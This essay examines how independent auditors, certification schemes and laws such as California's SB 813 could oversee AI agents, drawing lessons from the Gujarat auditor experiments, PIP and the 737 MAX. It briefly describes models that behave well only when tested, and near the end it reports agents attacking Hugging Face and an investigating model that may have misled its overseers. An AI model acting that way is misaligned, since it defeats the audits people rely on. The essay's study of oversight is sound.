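ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It doesn't say how many they failed. If the tests were split evenly, each category had about 417, and even with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate in each category would be 0.7 percent. That bound applies to adversarial tests, so it doesn't predict how often the agents fail on ordinary calls.

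AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that a certificate should inform a bank's judgement and never replace it. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". At present, a flaw in AIUC's own tests would affect every AIUC-1 certificate.

### Auditing the developer

AVERI wants outside auditors to examine whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by its founder Miles Brundage and more than 30 others, proposes giving auditors deep access to confidential information so they can verify developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover how a company uses its models internally, protects them, and makes decisions about safety.

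The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit, which the paper recommends as a baseline for all frontier AI. This level roughly matches current practice, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. At the highest level, auditors would check continuously, with methods that withstand deliberate deception, so that even rival governments could rely on the results.

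An AI company could deceive testers by supplying a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Access to the company's records and staff gives auditors a way to detect this. Such an audit could show a bank whether to trust a vendor's test reports, but the bank would still need evidence about its own deployment.

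AVERI doesn't plan to sell audits, which removes one conflict of interest. It had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million from donors by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). One donor, AIUC, would gain from greater demand for audits, so a smaller conflict remains.

### Regulatory markets and California's law

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private bodies. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of harmful prescriptions. Companies would have to buy oversight from a private regulator of their choice, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would license the regulators, check their results and revoke the licence of any that failed.

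Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI themselves. If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. The government can prevent this if it can measure each regulator's results, as it could with common prescription errors. For rare disasters, a lenient regulator's record would look the same as a strict one's until a disaster happened.

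Legal services in England and Wales already work somewhat like this. A public body, the Legal Services Board, oversees several regulators, including the one that authorised Garfield.Law.

California considered a version for AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill's changes. An early draft would have had the state's Attorney General designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI systems and withdraw certificates. A certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators later reduced that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, and then dropped the presumption too.

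That legal protection would have given companies equally strong reasons to seek a certificate and to look for an undemanding certifier. An injured patient could have lost a case because of someone else's poor audit. Without the protection, patients don't face that risk, but companies have less reason to take part.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). *SB 813* (full text at GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. Companies don't have to hire these auditors, and the state doesn't endorse the systems the auditors assess. In a lawsuit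 over harm, an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

The agency must also set up procedures to suspend or end a verifier's designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor cybersecurity. But the law gives neither the agency nor the verifiers any power to stop an AI agent.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards auditing requirements. Virginia's legislature has only ordered a study of whether to create a framework for such verifiers (PolicyRisk), under a law in effect since July 2026.

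### An experiment with auditors' incentives

The best evidence on whether independence changes what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for audits under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

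Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference doesn't just reflect better auditors.

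Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Honest reports seem to have made the regulator's threats more believable.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment also works only if there are enough competent assessors, and few firms can yet audit an AI agent. Still, companies chose their own auditors under the old Gujarat system, which is also the feature of AIUC-1 that most worries its critics.

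Re-checks should be easier for agents than for chimneys, because a second team can run the same version on the same cases. Suppose an assessor falsely passes 10 percent of cases and the issuer re-checks a random 20. If each re-check reliably exposes a false pass, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

An assessor who expects to lose its accreditation if caught has good reason not to try.

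### Two failures of delegated approval

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. In Europe, manufacturers of such devices choose and pay a private, government-designated "notified body" to check them. PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

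According to a 2017 judgment by the European Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit and never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland's inspectors, as the firm has stressed, but the announcements gave PIP time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The court held that European law at the time imposed no general duty to make surprise visits. The EU has since required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

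The Boeing 737 MAX shows a different weakness, because Boeing paid some of the people who approved it. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. They know the designs far better than a visiting inspector could. But in a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39 percent of those who responded reported undue pressure, according to the US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020).

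The MAX had new software that could push the nose down based on one sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the tail at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't know about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

The FAA has delegated approvals for decades, while airline travel has become very safe, so these cases don't show that delegation always fails. But an issuer that relies on others needs its own access to the evidence and must be told about changes made after the assessment. PIP's outside assessor was separate from the company but saw too little. At Boeing, the people with the best view of the design worked for the company that wanted approval. An AI vendor's own test team is in a similar position to Boeing's employees, so an issuer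 should use its findings but also protect staff who report problems directly to the issuer.

### Could credentials shut out competitors?

A strict issuer can also do harm. Economists have argued at least since Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing lets members of a profession keep others out and charge more. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) found that American workers with a required licence earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one. Higher pay could reflect better work, but stricter licensing of dentists raised prices without improving dental health, according to *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000), which compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with different rules.

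Members of a profession have also used licensing boards against competitors. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board was not exempt from competition law unless the state actively supervised it. California's SB 813 requires standards working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge is useful, but they could favour tests that their companies' products already pass.

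The cost of assessment could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If each assessment costs $100,000 and an agent needs one every month, the annual bill is $1.2 million. A vendor with 1,000 customers can spread that cost, but a small clinic that has built its own agent can't.

Other studies are more favourable to licensing. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that early American laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. *The New Closed Shop?* (Redbird, 2017) found no overall rise in wages after occupations became licensed.

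Kleiner and Soltas (2023) weighed the costs and benefits of licensing in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*. Consumers valued licensed work more, which offset about 80 percent of the higher prices. Licensing still caused a net loss equal to 12 percent of the total value that workers and consumers gained from the occupation. But the study covered occupations that some states license and others don't, so it is weaker evidence about work such as surgery, which every state restricts.

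The case for a compulsory credential is strongest where a mistake is serious, hard to undo and likely to hurt somebody who didn't choose the agent, such as when an agent releases other people's money or renews their medicines. For an agent that drafts internal reports, a voluntary certificate would inform buyers and leave them free to choose a cheaper product without one.

An issuer can also limit the harm to competition by accepting equivalent evidence from any qualified assessor and charging less to re-check minor updates. Hsu and colleagues would make Levels 1 and 2 cheap and keep independent assessment mainly for riskier agents.

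### What an independent issuer would need

An issuer needs complete logs and the exact model version it is judging. AIUC-1 partly meets this need, if auditors review production logs as Sensiba describes. SB 813 gives verifiers no right to demand records. The European Union has a stronger arrangement for general-purpose models, with a panel of 60 independent experts since June 2026. A third of the panel's members can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a company, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). But the panel examines models, not the agents that banks or hospitals use.

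Surprise tests would stop a company from tightening its controls for inspection day. Europe's medical device rules now include them, but SB 813 doesn't require them. An issuer of agent credentials could send test cases through ordinary channels, for example by posing as a supplier with a forged invoice. A few people at the bank would know, and software would block any payment. AIUC's quarterly tests would be more informative if the company didn't know when they were coming.

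Random tests alone may not be enough. In another Gujarat experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, partly because the regulator's inspectors were better than random selection at finding the worst offenders. An issuer should test some agents at random and focus the rest of its effort on agents that have drawn complaints or have unusual logs.

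A public registry would let a hospital check an agent's scope, version and expiry date before relying on it, and learn of any suspension. American patients can already look up a doctor's licence with the state board. California's planned registry will list AI auditors, not agents. Hsu and colleagues leave open what role a registry would have.

Companies also need a way to appeal, because issuers could punish them by mistake or out of spite. The California Department of Motor Vehicles offers a prompt hearing after it suspends a driverless car permit. The general ISO rules for bodies that certify management systems, including AI management systems, require an appeals process. SB 813 requires the state to write procedures for suspending verifiers but doesn't mention appeals. Patients and customers should be able to challenge a credential too, since a company won't appeal a decision to approve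 its own agent.

If countries recognised each other's credentials, companies would not have to repeat the same tests in each one. ISO/IEC 42001 is closest to this, because national accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers and have agreements to recognise each other's work. American, Dutch and British bodies have all accredited the certifier BSI, for example. AIUC accredits its own auditors, so other countries have no public authority to rely on.

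The 737 MAX shows why countries should limit how far they rely on each other's approvals. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft, but after the second crash, China and the European Union grounded it before the United States did. A country could likewise accept another's test results for an AI agent but keep the power to stop the agent from operating within its own borders.

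Funding is the hardest requirement to meet. SB 813 forbids verifiers to accept fees that depend on the result, but they may still take payment from the company they assess. A verifier that often finds faults could therefore still lose customers. Gujarat's central fund and random assignment removed that pressure, and no scheme that now certifies AI agents has both.

Investigations can also cost more than a nonprofit can easily afford. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate how the company's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. TNW reports that METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, because a version of it had taken part in the attack.

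An issuer could instead collect a levy from every company that runs agents in a regulated field. If 1,000 deployments each paid $20,000 a year, the levy would raise $20 million a year, enough for 50 investigations of that size. Larger deployments could pay more so that small clinics paid less.

How the fund pays assessors also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulatory markets and finds that paying private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies adjust to how closely regulators look, and the regulators then have less reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators every time, unless the government finds that they missed a danger they should have caught. For agents, the issuer could re-check a sample of each assessor's work and withhold the fee where the assessor had missed a serious fault.
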